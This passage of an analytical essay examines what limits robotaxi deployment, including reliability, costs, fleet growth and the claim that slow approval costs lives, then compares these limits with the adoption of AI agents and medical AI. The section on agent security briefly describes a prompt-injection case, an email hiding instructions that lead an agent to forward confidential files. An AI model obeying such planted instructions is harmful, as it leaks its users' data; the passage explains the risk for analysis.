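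The April restriction in Phoenix is evidence against this explanation. Waymo's committee acted more than six months before the California order, in a state that had welcomed driverless cars for years. Waymo might still have feared a reaction from Arizona, and the account comes from the company itself, but it shows that Waymo was restricting freeway driving well before the police video.

Waymo's refusal in Austin also shows that it does not stop whenever officials object. But Texas had not yet begun to enforce its authorization requirement, so Waymo could refuse with little risk of losing permission to operate. A company that stops only when it fears an enforceable order might also have refused, which weakens this evidence.

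Cruise's long absence from driverless service in Texas is harder to explain as an attempt to placate officials, because a brief pause might have been enough. By staying out for more than a year, Cruise gave up experience and revenue that it needed to keep GM's support, which suggests that Cruise, GM or both saw a deeper problem.

Like fear of damages, fear of an order isn't always a barrier separate from unreliability. It is separate only if officials would stop cars that are safer than the human drivers they replace. This is hard to judge for freeway construction zones without knowing how often human drivers enter closed lanes. Waymo's safety board looked at how often people illegally pass school buses before it decided on that recall, but neither Waymo nor the DMV offered a similar comparison when they explained the freeway restrictions.

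## Costs, vehicles and staff

A company may keep a lawful and reliable robotaxi off the road because each ride would lose money. Waymo's finances suggest that this matters. Hong reports that Other Bets, the Alphabet division that includes Waymo, lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. It lost $1.43 billion in the same quarter a year earlier. Some of the loss comes from other businesses, and Alphabet does not report Waymo's results separately.

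### What a ride costs

The largest cost is developing the driving system, and each of the main American companies has spent billions on it. Smith and Wansley divide the remaining costs into those for each new market, each vehicle and each mile.

Waymo's co-chief executive said in 2024 that the equipment on one of its cars could cost as much as $100,000. Baidu said the same year that its robotaxi cost less than $30,000 to build, including the car. Waymo has since introduced a cheaper vehicle, so the gap may have narrowed.

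Removing the driver saves less than the driver's share of the fare. In New York, Uber and Lyft drivers receive about 75 to 80 percent of the base fare, but they use some of it to buy, clean and maintain their cars. A robotaxi company pays those costs itself. It also needs people to charge the cars, respond to the cars' requests for help and retrieve cars that get stuck. In November 2023, Cruise employed 1.5 operations workers per car. Waymo has asked DoorDash delivery drivers to shut its cars' doors.

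Depots are expensive because the company wants them near its passengers, where land costs most, whereas an Uber driver parks at home and pays for the drive into town.

Robotaxis also drive many miles that earn no fares. In California, 47.9 percent of Waymo's miles in the third quarter of 2026 had no rider aboard, up from 41.1 percent the quarter before, according to Hubbard. The average ride was 4.25 miles, but the car drove about 8.2 miles in total for each ride.

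Waymo can recover some of these costs through higher fares, and Zipper notes that many people in San Francisco seem willing to pay them. In spring 2025, the price-comparison app Obi found average fares there of $20.43 for Waymo, $15.58 for Uber and $14.44 for Lyft.

### A break-even example

The cost of a ride depends on a few quantities:

$$\text{cost per ride} = \frac{V/L + sw + km}{m(1-e)/d}$$

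The numerator is the yearly cost of one car. $V$ is the car's price including equipment, $L$ is how many years it lasts, $s$ is the number of workers per car, $w$ is the yearly cost of each worker, $k$ is other costs per mile, and $m$ is miles driven per year. The denominator is the number of rides the car gives in a year, where $e$ is the share of miles driven empty and $d$ is the length of a ride.

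Suppose that:

- a car costs $150,000 with its equipment and lasts five years;
- the company has one operations worker for every two cars, and each worker costs $60,000 a year;
- charging, repairs, insurance and depot space cost 60 cents a mile;
- each car drives 50,000 miles a year, close to Waymo's average;
- rides and empty miles match Waymo's California figures for the third quarter of 2026.

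The car then costs $90,000 a year and provides about 6,100 rides. Each of the other rows in the table changes only one assumption.

| Case | Yearly cost of one car | Rides per year | Cost per ride |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | $90,000 | 6,100 | $14.70 |
| 1.5 workers per car, as at Cruise in 2023 | $150,000 | 6,100 | $24.50 |
| A $30,000 car | $66,000 | 6,100 | $10.80 |
| 41.1 percent of miles empty | $90,000 | 6,900 | $13.00 |

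The first car earns about $32,600 a year after these costs at a fare of $20, but barely breaks even at $15, roughly what Uber and Lyft charged. At $20, the company can afford just over one worker per car. A company with Cruise's staffing would lose money on every ride, even if its cars were lawful and safe.

These earnings also have to pay for developing the software. A fleet of 4,000 such cars would earn about $130 million a year, but Other Bets lost more than 15 times that in a single quarter. If development and head-office costs came to $3 billion a year, Waymo would need more than 90,000 cars to cover them, which gives it a strong reason to expand quickly.

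### How unreliability raises the bill

Cruise's cars needed remote assistance every four to five miles in late 2023. At that rate, a ride that takes 8.2 miles of driving would need help almost twice. If each request takes two minutes of a worker's time and the worker costs $30 an hour, remote assistance adds about $1.80 to the cost of the ride.

Waymo reported 161,824 remote-assistance stops in California in the third quarter of 2026, or about one every 200 miles. On the same assumptions, these stops add only 4 cents to the cost of each ride. The two companies may not have counted help in the same way, and Waymo needs spare staff for events like the San Francisco power cut. Still, the difference shows how better software can turn an unaffordable service into a profitable one. Some of Waymo's remote staff work in the Philippines, which probably lowers the cost further.

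Unreliability can also reduce income. Waymo's California rides fell to about 288,000 a week in July and August when, as Hubbard points out, its cars were mostly off the freeways. They rose to 357,000 in September after freeway service resumed. Other things also changed that summer, but a service that can't use freeways is less useful for long trips. The company still has to pay for its cars when ridership falls.

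### Where the cars go

Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). It also wanted 8,000 by the end of 2026 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*), but it will almost certainly miss that target, since the recall at the end of November covered its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. To reach 20,000 on time, it would have to add about 1,200 cars a month, when it added only about 1,400 in the previous year.

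Neither the federal cap on exemptions nor a general shortage of money explains the slow growth. The cap doesn't apply to Waymo's converted cars, and in 2026 Waymo raised $16 billion from investors, who valued it at $126 billion, and borrowed another $5 billion. The loan was expensive, though. *Complement our equity financing with debt* (Dina, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the interest rate was 5.25 percentage points above the benchmark. That margin alone costs about $260 million a year, which suggests the lenders saw a real risk of not being repaid.

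Fleet sizes by city give a better idea of what limits growth. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) relays Bloomberg's September estimates, many of which are minimums.

| City | Waymo's cars | Service area, square miles | Cars per square mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 1,200 | 330 | 3.6 |
| Los Angeles | 900 | 120 | 7.5 |
| Phoenix | 500 | 350 | 1.4 |
| Dallas | 100 | 50 | 2 |
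| Houston | 50 | 50 | 1 |

Waymo has fewer cars in Phoenix than in San Francisco or Los Angeles, even though it has worked there longest and Arizona requires much less of it than California does. This suggests that permissive law doesn't attract the most cars. The small fleets in Dallas and Houston are weaker evidence because service there opened only in 2026. The most likely explanation for Phoenix is demand. In a dense city, the next passenger is usually closer, so the car drives fewer empty miles between fares.

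Demand may be starting to limit Waymo even in California. Its cars drove 18 percent more miles there in the third quarter than in the second, but gave 3 percent fewer rides. Hubbard suggests the fleet may have grown faster than demand, although the company may also have been preparing to serve new areas. California's utilities commission had approved a much larger territory in mid-August. In late October, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles of service within a week across Los Angeles, the Bay Area, San Diego, Nashville and Orlando (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). A larger territory may bring in more passengers, but it spreads the same cars more thinly.

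### Opening a city without a permit

Even where no permit is needed, a company needs time to start service in a new city. It first maps the streets, usually with people driving the cars, then tests with safety drivers and later with employees as passengers. Meanwhile, it has to find depots with enough electricity, hire cleaners and mechanics, and make sure it has enough remote staff.

Florida required no state permit for this, and neither did Texas until May 2026, so Miami and Austin show roughly how long the work takes without the wait for a state permit.

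| Stage | Austin | Miami |
|---|---|---|
| Tests with a safety driver | From 2023 | From early 2025 |
| Driverless rides for employees | March 2024 | November 2025 |
| Rides for the public | March 2025 | January 2026 |

Waymo took about a year to set up its service in Miami and longer in Austin. The last stage took a year in Austin and about two months in Miami, probably because Waymo had more experience by then. In Austin and Atlanta, Uber cleans and repairs the cars and runs the depots, so Waymo has less to set up.

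A permit that takes six months may cause no delay if the company can test its cars and build its depots while it waits. It causes more delay if the company won't pay for a depot until it is sure of approval.

### Why Ford and Volkswagen gave up on Argo AI

Argo AI, founded in 2016, had more than 2,000 employees and billions of dollars from Ford and Volkswagen. In May 2022 it began driverless tests in Miami and Austin, with its own employees as passengers. Five months later, both carmakers stopped funding it and Argo closed.

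Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. It said Argo could not attract new investors, and that it would rather spend its own money on driver assistance, which it could sell sooner. Its chief executive, Jim Farley, said the industry had spent an estimated $100 billion or more on Level 4 driving, but no one had found a way to make a profit at scale. Volkswagen said it wanted to concentrate on projects that would reach the market quickly.

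Argo had already removed the safety drivers from some cars in two permissive states, so lack of permission did not stop it there. Its backers' reasons involved both reliability and cost, because a system that needs many more years of engineering also needs funding for those years. General Motors gave similar reasons when it stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis two years later.

### What people in the industry blame

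People who work on self-driving cars often say that the law is the main obstacle. Fortune (2025) quotes Kerry Xu, who runs the Chinese developer WeRide's business in Singapore, saying that the technology is "clearly mature enough to scale" and that the remaining task is to work with governments on regulation. She may be right about Singapore, but executives have an incentive to blame regulators, since doing so lets them avoid telling investors that the product isn't ready.

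The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed industry leaders in 2021, 2023 and January 2025. About 60 percent named regulation as the biggest bottleneck to adoption in 2023, much as in 2021, according to *Autonomous vehicles moving forward*. The average share naming technology rose from 26 to 32 percent between those two surveys. *Where to next?* reports that in 2025 leaders ranked high costs as the biggest problem, and regulation and liability in the middle.

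McKinsey changed its question, so the answers don't show that experts changed their minds between 2023 and 2025. The earlier surveys asked what was holding back adoption, and the third asked about difficulties in developing the systems. The mobility news site Movemnt reports that the third survey covered 91 decision-makers, of whom 43 were from the European Union, 35 from North America and 13 from Asia. European makers need approval before they sell a car, so the worldwide results may not describe Texas well.

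The respondents also pushed back their forecasts, by two to three years on average between the first and second surveys and by another one to two years before the third. McKinsey suggested that technical obstacles, a shortage of capital and unfinished regulation might explain the first change. The respondents' growing concern about technology deserves more weight than their complaints about the law, since companies have little to gain from admitting that their own systems are the problem.

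### Laws that make the cars more expensive

Some laws unrelated to how safely the cars drive slow deployment by raising costs. In September 2024 the United States raised its tariff on electric cars made in China to 100 percent. Waymo's newest vehicle is a van that the Chinese carmaker Zeekr builds, and Waymo adds the driving system in Arizona. If the van cost $40,000 before the tariff, the tariff would add $40,000, or about $1.30 per ride in the break-even example.

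A Commerce Department rule from January 2025 bars cars whose driving or communications software has close links to China, starting with model year 2027, and extends to communications hardware from model year 2030. The rule allows Waymo to install its own software in a Chinese van but prevents Baidu from bringing its cheap robotaxi to America. Waymo also plans to use a Hyundai, which would make it less dependent on China.

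The government defends these measures as protection for national security and American industry. Lifting them might well make robotaxis cheaper and more numerous. Regulation therefore partly explains the high costs, but relaxing safety rules would not lower the tariff.

City parking rules can also raise costs. *The Robotaxi Curb Dilemma* (Hubbard, 2026) describes a simulation by researchers at two University of California campuses, in which 1,700 robotaxis gave 68,000 rides a day in San Francisco. When the cars could not wait at the curb between rides, they drove about 351,000 miles a day. Letting them wait there reduced the mileage, which could make the service cheaper.

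## The argument that slow approval costs lives

If driverless cars crash less than human drivers do, keeping them off the road means more crashes, and someone will die if the delay is long enough. This argument predates the robotaxi business. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warned that waiting for perfect cars would cause deaths by leaving flawed human drivers at the wheel. Mark Rosekind, who ran NHTSA, agreed that year: "We can't stand idly by while we wait for the perfect."

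Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer, who both work for think tanks, blame Congress in the Washington Examiner's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* (2026). They note that more than 278,000 people died on American roads from 2018 to 2024, after two bills on self-driving cars failed. They concede that the bills would not have prevented all these deaths, but think that introducing the cars sooner and in more places would have saved many lives. They call the victims of excessive caution an "invisible graveyard" and apply the same lesson to AI policy.

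R Street's *Slow approval of self-driving cars is costing lives* compares approving self-driving cars to approving new drugs. If the Food and Drug Administration approves a harmful drug, it faces bad headlines and questions from Congress. If it is slow to approve a good one, the patients who suffer don't know what they missed, so officials have a reason to be too cautious. The same is true of robotaxis. The case of the woman dragged by a Cruise car was widely reported, but nobody can identify a pedestrian who would have been safe if a Waymo had replaced a human driver. The comparison is imperfect under American law, because a drug maker needs approval before it sells a drug, while a carmaker certifies its own vehicles.

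The argument has four premises:

1. Driverless cars are safer than the driving they replace.
2. Rules delayed them.
3. Without those rules, they would have spread widely.
4. Their early spread would not have caused other harm that canceled the benefit.

All four have to be true of the same period. Waymo's crash record in 2026 can't show that a law cost lives in 2018.

### What people knew in 2017

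Frazier and Thierer write that the bills failed despite "clear evidence" that the cars were safer than the average driver in many contexts. Such evidence now exists in the IIHS study, where Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

Congress may have been wrong to let the bills fail, but it had no proof that self-driving cars were safer than human drivers. In November 2017, RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* described small fleets with trained safety drivers, and said there was no accepted way to tell whether a car was safer than a human driver. Waymo was just starting to take the backup drivers out of a few cars. Three years later, Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) wrote that identifying the companies whose cars were safer than human drivers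 was "proving quite difficult", partly because developers measured safety in different ways.

Frazier and Thierer also mention that road deaths rose after the bills failed, but deaths fell in both 2018 and 2019. They rose in 2020 and 2021, during the pandemic, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026).

The bills would not have removed the most important legal barriers either. Frazier and Thierer acknowledge that the bills left states free to regulate road safety mostly as before, and they regret that the bills did not tackle restrictive state and local rules. New York could therefore probably have kept its requirement for a driver, while Arizona and Texas already allowed driverless cars. Frazier and Thierer also write that just ten cities have authorized driverless cars. That figure is far too low, since Texas law alone allows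 them in every city in the state.

Carney (2026), in *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, argues that trial lawyers, who profit from crash injuries, are the biggest obstacle to wide adoption. Trial lawyers did oppose the 2017 bills, but so did unions and insurers. In Massachusetts and Washington, the main objection has been job losses.

### RAND's comparison of early and late release

*The Enemy of Good*, a RAND study by Kalra and Groves (2017), gives the best-known estimate of how many lives could be lost by waiting. It compares a policy that lets consumers use self-driving cars once the cars are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with policies that require them to be 75 or 90 percent safer.

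The user of the model chooses how fast driving would grow without the new cars and how much safer human-driven cars will become. The other inputs are how widely and quickly the new cars spread, how much extra travel they cause, how safe they are at first and later, and whether owners can upgrade old ones. The model then estimates each year's deaths with and without self-driving cars. In simplified form, the deaths with them are

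$$D = M_h r_h + M_a r_a$$

where $M_h$ and $M_a$ are the miles that humans and automated cars drive, and $r_h$ and $r_a$ are their deaths per mile.

Kalra and Groves tried 500 sets of assumptions. Over 30 years, early release saved at least as many lives as waiting in every case. Over 15 years it saved more in "nearly all conditions", according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. RAND published this pair of scenarios as an illustration:

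| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release | 10% better than the average human | About 90% better |
| Cars become about 90% safer | 2035 | 2040 |
| Cars do 80% of all driving | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Waiting leads to about 520,000 more deaths in this example, but few of them occur in the early years. If the first cars did 5 percent of the driving and were 10 percent safer, they would prevent 0.5 percent of deaths, or fewer than 200 of the 37,000 that occurred in 2016. Cars that did 80 percent of the driving and were 90 percent safer would prevent 72 percent, or almost 27,000 a year. Early release saves more lives mainly because the cars start to spread and improve sooner, a process that takes decades.

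The result also depends on how the cars improve. If they could become much safer without wide use, waiting would cause few extra deaths. Kalra and Groves thought such improvement implausible, but Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles suggest it may be plausible. The evidence was limited, but Waymo seems to have met something like RAND's stricter standard while its service was still small.

The study cannot show that real laws delayed the cars. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) explains that the model does not predict how fast the cars will improve or spread. If users assume the cars were ready in 2020, they will find that lives were lost from 2020 onward. The late-release scenario also assumes a rule that cars must be almost perfect, which the federal government never set. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse had co-founded Nuro, the delivery-vehicle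 company, and said he had no influence on the work.

### How many deaths a larger fleet could have prevented

NHTSA's death counts and rates imply that Americans drove about 22.3 trillion miles from 2018 to 2024, with one death for every 80 million miles. Waymo had driven 271 million miles without a human driver in its whole history up to June 2026. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about

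$$\frac{271}{80} \approx 3.4$$

deaths over that distance. If Waymo's fleet had driven ten times as far, it could have prevented at most about 34 deaths, and only if its cars were never in a fatal crash. That is one death in every 8,200 of those that Frazier and Thierer cite. The national rate may not match the streets where Waymo drives, but no plausible correction would close a gap that large.

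To prevent 1 percent of the deaths, perfect cars would have had to do 1 percent of the driving, or about 32 billion miles a year. At 50,000 miles a year per car, close to Waymo's average, that would take about 640,000 robotaxis, all in service from the start of 2018. In November 2026 Waymo had 4,488. The House bill would eventually have let each maker obtain exemptions for 100,000 vehicles a year. If one company had put 100,000 perfect robotaxis on the road, they would have prevented about 63 deaths a year.

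The case is stronger for injuries. Waymo calculates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, so a fleet that drove ten times as far might have avoided about 8,400. Waymo also estimated that its cars, driving a little over 4 million miles a week, were preventing one serious-injury crash about every eight days.

### If the whole industry had started sooner

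Supporters of the argument can reply that freedom to deploy earlier would have led to far more than ten times the driving, because growth compounds. More cars bring more experience, which improves the software and attracts passengers and investors. Frazier and Thierer cite J. Storrs Hall's book *Where Is My Flying Car?*, which argues that overregulation "clobbered the learning curve" for nuclear power and flying cars and drove talented people out of engineering.

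Waymo has grown quickly at times. Its weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. Its driverless mileage had reached 127 million by September 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025), and more than doubled in the next nine months.

Delaying driverless cars could eventually lead to thousands of additional deaths. Suppose these cars will one day do half of all American driving, with 80 percent fewer deaths per mile. They would then prevent 40 percent of road deaths, or about 14,700 a year at the 2025 total. If a law set the whole process back by one year, the country would eventually lose a full year of that benefit, and about 14,700 more people would die.

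But almost none of those deaths would have happened yet. If everything had happened a year sooner, Waymo would already have driven the miles it will drive over the next twelve months. With an average of 10,000 cars, that is about 500 million miles, in which human drivers would cause about six deaths. Compounding is therefore a good reason to worry about delay now, but it does not mean that faster approval would have prevented a large share of the 278,000 deaths.

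It also matters whether the law delayed the whole industry or only its arrival in certain cities. To show an industry-wide delay, we would need evidence such as:

- a developer whose cars could safely drive without a human but had nowhere to run them;
- investors who withdrew, or put in less, because the 2017 bills failed;
- systems that improved faster after a change in the law gave them more roads to learn on.

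Most of the evidence is against this. Waymo left Austin in 2019 although Texas was open to it, and raised billions from investors the next year even though the bills had failed. Waymo's growth has also slowed without any obvious legal cause. eWeek wrote that the company could reach a million rides a week by early 2026 if it kept up its pace, but by November it was giving just over half that many. Some loss of this kind is still possible, because companies that were never founded would not appear in the record.

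### Extra driving

A safer car can still cause more crashes in total if people use it for more travel. Zipper gives the example of cars that are 20 percent safer per mile but increase total driving by 30 percent. Crashes would rise by 4 percent, because $0.8 \times 1.3 = 1.04$. If $s$ is the reduction in crashes per mile, the increase in driving that cancels it is

$$g = \frac{s}{1-s}$$

| Fewer crashes per mile | Extra driving that cancels the benefit |
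|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 80% | 400% |

Waymo says its cars would have to increase driving by more than 80 percent to cause more crashes overall, which it considers unrealistic. Waymo understates its case, because with 80 percent fewer crashes per mile, driving would have to grow to five times its previous level before total crashes rose.

Empty miles are already a large part of the extra driving. Based on the share of empty miles Hubbard reported for California, Waymo's cars drive about 1.92 miles for every mile with a passenger. If a Waymo has 82 percent fewer injury crashes per mile than a human driver, it would still cut injury crashes by about 65 percent when it replaces a trip in the passenger's own car, which would have no empty miles. A robotaxi only 10 percent safer per mile than a human would increase them by about 73 percent. RAND's minimum standard,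 which it applied to cars that consumers buy, would therefore be far too low for a robotaxi service like Waymo's.

The safety benefit also depends on what kind of travel robotaxis replace. Zipper points out that public transit is exceptionally safe, so a passenger who switches from a train to a robotaxi probably faces more risk. Privately owned driverless cars could also increase driving by encouraging people to live hours from work. Waymo cites studies in which shared driverless cars greatly reduce total driving, but its own cars are empty for almost half their miles, so it is not yet achieving that. At Waymo's present injury rates, extra driving would probably reduce the safety benefit but not eliminate it.

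### Backlash and the right safety standard

Nidhi Kalra did not think her results justified releasing the cars as soon as they drove slightly better than people, because a serious crash could turn the public against the cars and halt the industry, possibly causing "the greatest loss of life over time". She thought the right standard probably lay between slightly better than average and nearly perfect.

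Suppose early release brings the whole process forward by one year but carries a 25 percent chance of a crash that sets it back by five years. The expected setback is 1.25 years, which is more than the year gained, so early release leads to more deaths on average. If the chance is 10 percent, the expected setback is only six months and early release is worthwhile.

So far, serious crashes have harmed individual companies more than the industry. Uber gave up its self-driving unit after the death in Tempe, and Cruise never recovered from the crash in San Francisco, but Waymo kept operating after both. This suggests Kalra's worst case is unlikely, although both crashes happened when few people used the cars. A low crash rate doesn't prevent official action, as California's freeway order showed.

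People who want self-driving cars on the road disagree about how much safer than human drivers the cars should have to be. In a discussion in the newsletter Changing Lanes, contributors debated a proposal to require them to be ten times as safe. One critic called the number arbitrary, since a traffic authority would boast about cutting serious crashes per mile by 25 percent, and nobody would require a roundabout to be ten times as safe as the intersection it replaced. Another contributor would allow cars slightly worse than the average human driver if the companies were strictly liable, meaning they would pay for damage even when they had not been careless. This contributor argued that states let below-average humans drive and that experience on real roads would help the cars improve.

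The main reply was political. Many people oppose robotaxis for reasons unrelated to safety, and a high standard may win over the undecided. A critic answered that determined opponents would keep asking for more. The unions' opposition in Massachusetts supports the critic's point, since it was mainly about jobs.

Whether a company meets a standard of ten times as safe as human drivers also depends heavily on which crashes the standard counts. Waymo has 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers, which makes it about 20 times as safe by that measure, but its 82 percent reduction in all injury crashes makes it only five to six times as safe. For deaths, the formula in RAND's *Driving to Safety* would require about 2.75 billion miles without a death, ten times the distance Waymo had driven by June 2026. A rule based on deaths would therefore keep even the company with the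 best evidence off the road for years.

Matching the average driver's safety is a more sensible starting point, but regulators should measure it per trip. A robotaxi that is empty for 48 percent of its miles has to be about 48 percent safer per mile to be as safe per trip as a private car with no empty miles.

### Other ways to prevent the same deaths

Zipper objects that governments could save lives more cheaply with measures that already work, such as traffic cameras, narrower lanes, protected bike lanes and devices that stop drivers from speeding. He notes that Helsinki and Oslo, neither of which has robotaxis, have each gone a year without a pedestrian or cyclist death. He fears that politicians will use the promise of driverless cars as an excuse to put off unpopular changes.

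Waymo replies that a country can do both, and that private investors are paying for its cars. It also argues that its technology prevents more kinds of crash than most alternatives. Automatic emergency braking, for example, roughly halves rear-end crashes, but those are only about a quarter of all crashes, so it prevents about one crash in eight.

Waymo is right that a city can permit robotaxis and build bike lanes at the same time, so the existence of cheaper safety measures is a poor reason to refuse permission. But those measures do give some reason to doubt that the failure of the 2017 bills was the great missed opportunity in road safety. American road deaths fell by about 2,600 between 2024 and 2025, although people drove slightly more. That drop is about 77 times the number of deaths that a fleet with ten times Waymo's mileage could have prevented in its whole history. Deaths fell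 by another 4.3 percent in the first quarter of 2026 from a year earlier, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate*. As human driving gets safer, replacing a mile of it with a robotaxi mile saves fewer lives.

### Which premises hold

| Premise | In 2017 | In late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The cars are safer than the driving they replace | Unproven | Very likely for injuries in Waymo's cars on city streets, but unproven for deaths and for other companies |
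| Rules delay them | Mostly false, since the open states had no service ready to launch | True in some places, most clearly Washington |
| They would spread widely without the rules | Very unlikely | Plausible, but cost and demand also limit the fleet |
| Early spread would not cause offsetting harm | Doubtful for cars only slightly safer than humans | Probably true at Waymo's injury rates |

The argument fails for 2017 because its first three premises were false or unproven. It is much stronger as a warning about present delays. If Waymo could put 200 cars in Washington, they would drive about 10 million miles a year. If those miles replaced human driving and the cars matched Waymo's average results elsewhere, each year of delay would mean about 31 more injury crashes in the city, about two of them involving serious injuries or a death.

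## What limits the use of AI agents and medical AI

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect other kinds of AI to spread slowly, as self-driving cars have, wherever mistakes have serious consequences. They argue this in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025.

### Why useful AI may spread slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor separate three processes that run at different speeds. Invention produces new methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Innovation turns those methods into products, and adoption is when people and organizations start using the products. A sudden improvement in a model therefore does not necessarily change how a hospital or bank works right away.

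They say safety is a major reason AI is adopted slowly where errors matter, because it is hard to test a complex model for every situation it will encounter. Their example is a sepsis prediction tool from Epic, which makes hospital record software. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had relied on the judgment of doctors who already suspected an infection.

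Narayanan and Kapoor see a similar difficulty in self-driving cars. The game-playing program AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself. Cars also improve through practice, but developers could expand the driving at each stage only as far as was safe, so the process took two decades. Narayanan and Kapoor call the difference between what a system can do and what it does reliably the "capability-reliability gap".

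Organizations are another cause of delay. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Factories gained little from electricity for decades, until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work around it.

Narayanan and Kapoor give law a smaller role because they think regulation often enforces limits that safety would require anyway, although they accept that rules for high-risk AI may become too burdensome. If they are right, removing a rule would often change little, because careful users would still wait for evidence. This fits Texas better than Washington, where the law is probably delaying a service that Waymo could start. The sepsis tool doesn't fit the thesis well either, because the risk of serious errors did not slow its adoption. Hundreds of American hospitals were using it before outside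 researchers measured how badly it performed.

The 2026 essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that slow adoption is evidence about institutions rather than AI. It argues that social media, search and smartphones, which spread in years rather than decades, are better comparisons than electricity or the personal computer. It also points to the AI company Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, which had by then written about 90 percent of its own code.

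But the essay concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor may be completely right about the speed of adoption. It mainly disagrees with them about how far AI will eventually change human life. The programming example also fits their view, since a programmer can often test code in seconds without harming anyone if it fails.

### Agents that need no permit

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as email, a web browser or a company database. A business can usually deploy one without government permission, so agents are in much the same legal position as robotaxis in Texas. If permission were the main limit on autonomous AI, we would expect many businesses to let agents work with little supervision.

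Most AI agents in use in 2025 did not work for long without a person intervening. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams, focusing on 86 systems in regular use or pilots. In 68 percent of the deployed systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and in 47 percent it took fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 teams gave their agents a fixed sequence of tasks. Only one let its agent explore freely, and it did so inside an isolated test environment.

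These limits resemble the ones car developers use. A fixed sequence of tasks narrows the operating conditions, and the person who checks the result does much the same job as a safety driver. Teams keep the sequences short because the chance of an error grows with each step. If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it completes ten steps correctly about 90 percent of the time, but 100 steps only 37 percent of the time.

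Pan and colleagues asked teams with deployed agents to rank their difficulties, but only 29 people answered this question. Of these, 38 percent (about eleven people) put technical performance first, which includes reliability, speed and the ability to handle more users. Compliance and user trust came first for 17 percent (about five), and transparency and governance for 3 percent (one). The ranking leaves out any agent that a company's lawyers stopped before launch. The teams were using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3. Much more capable models have since replaced these, so agents may now work for longer without a check.

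The 2026 surveys are larger, but most come from companies that sell tools for agents. For *The Unmet AI Needs Survey 2026*, DataRobot (2026) asked 413 practitioners and leaders in highly regulated industries what stood in the way of mission-critical agents, which can almost never be allowed to fail. Anthropic surveyed more than 500 technical leaders for *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, and the software company Arcade.dev quotes a figure from it. Jitterbit, which sells software for connecting business systems, and Docker, which sells tools for packaging and running software, also published surveys.

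| Obstacle | Share of respondents who named it |
|---|---|
| Reliability | 38% ranked technical performance first (Pan and colleagues, 29 respondents) |
| Security | 73% (DataRobot, 413 respondents); 40% called it the top obstacle (Docker) |
| Integration with existing systems | 56% (DataRobot); 46% called it the top obstacle (Anthropic's survey, more than 500 respondents) |
| Cost | 43% named high operating costs (DataRobot); under 15% named budget (Jitterbit) |
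| Law | 17% ranked compliance and user trust first (Pan and colleagues); 39% named security and compliance together as the main obstacle (Jitterbit) |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because DataRobot's respondents could name several obstacles while those in other surveys had to choose one. Vendors also tend to report as an obstacle the problem that their own product solves. Arcade.dev, which sells secure connections between agents and other software, emphasizes integration. Cleanlab sells reliability tools, and its *AI Agents in Production 2025* calls reliability the weakest layer. The surveys are therefore better evidence of which obstacles exist than of which one matters most.

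Cost seems to limit agents less than it limits robotaxis. Most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed paid for expensive models because the bill was negligible compared with the salaries of the nurses and engineers whose time the models saved. But Cleanlab found that cost was the top concern in smaller deployments.

Security overlaps with both reliability and law. A company's agent that reads email may open a message with hidden instructions to forward confidential files. If the agent reliably ignored such instructions, the company could safely give it more access, so part of the security problem is unreliability under attack. A leak may also lead to fines and lawsuits. As with car crashes, fear of these costs is a separate legal barrier only if they exceed the harm from the leak. The surveys don't separate the legal reasons for worrying about security from the others, so they may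 understate the effect of law.

Opposition from workers, which has helped keep robotaxis out of Massachusetts, hardly appears in the surveys. The 281 readers who answered a survey by The Information, a technology news site, ranked employee resistance last among the barriers. One likely reason is that an employer can buy an agent without a public decision that unions could block.

Agents have spread much faster than robotaxis did in Texas. In a survey by CrewAI, another vendor, 65 percent of 500 senior executives said their organizations already used agents, and all of them planned to expand that use (Digital Commerce 360, 2026). The spread of agents is closer to that of driver assistance, which also spread quickly with a human checking the work. However, 77 percent of organizations running agents in production had projects that stalled over data problems, according to Help Net Security's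 *Most agentic AI projects in production have stalled over data problems*.

### Models that their developers held back

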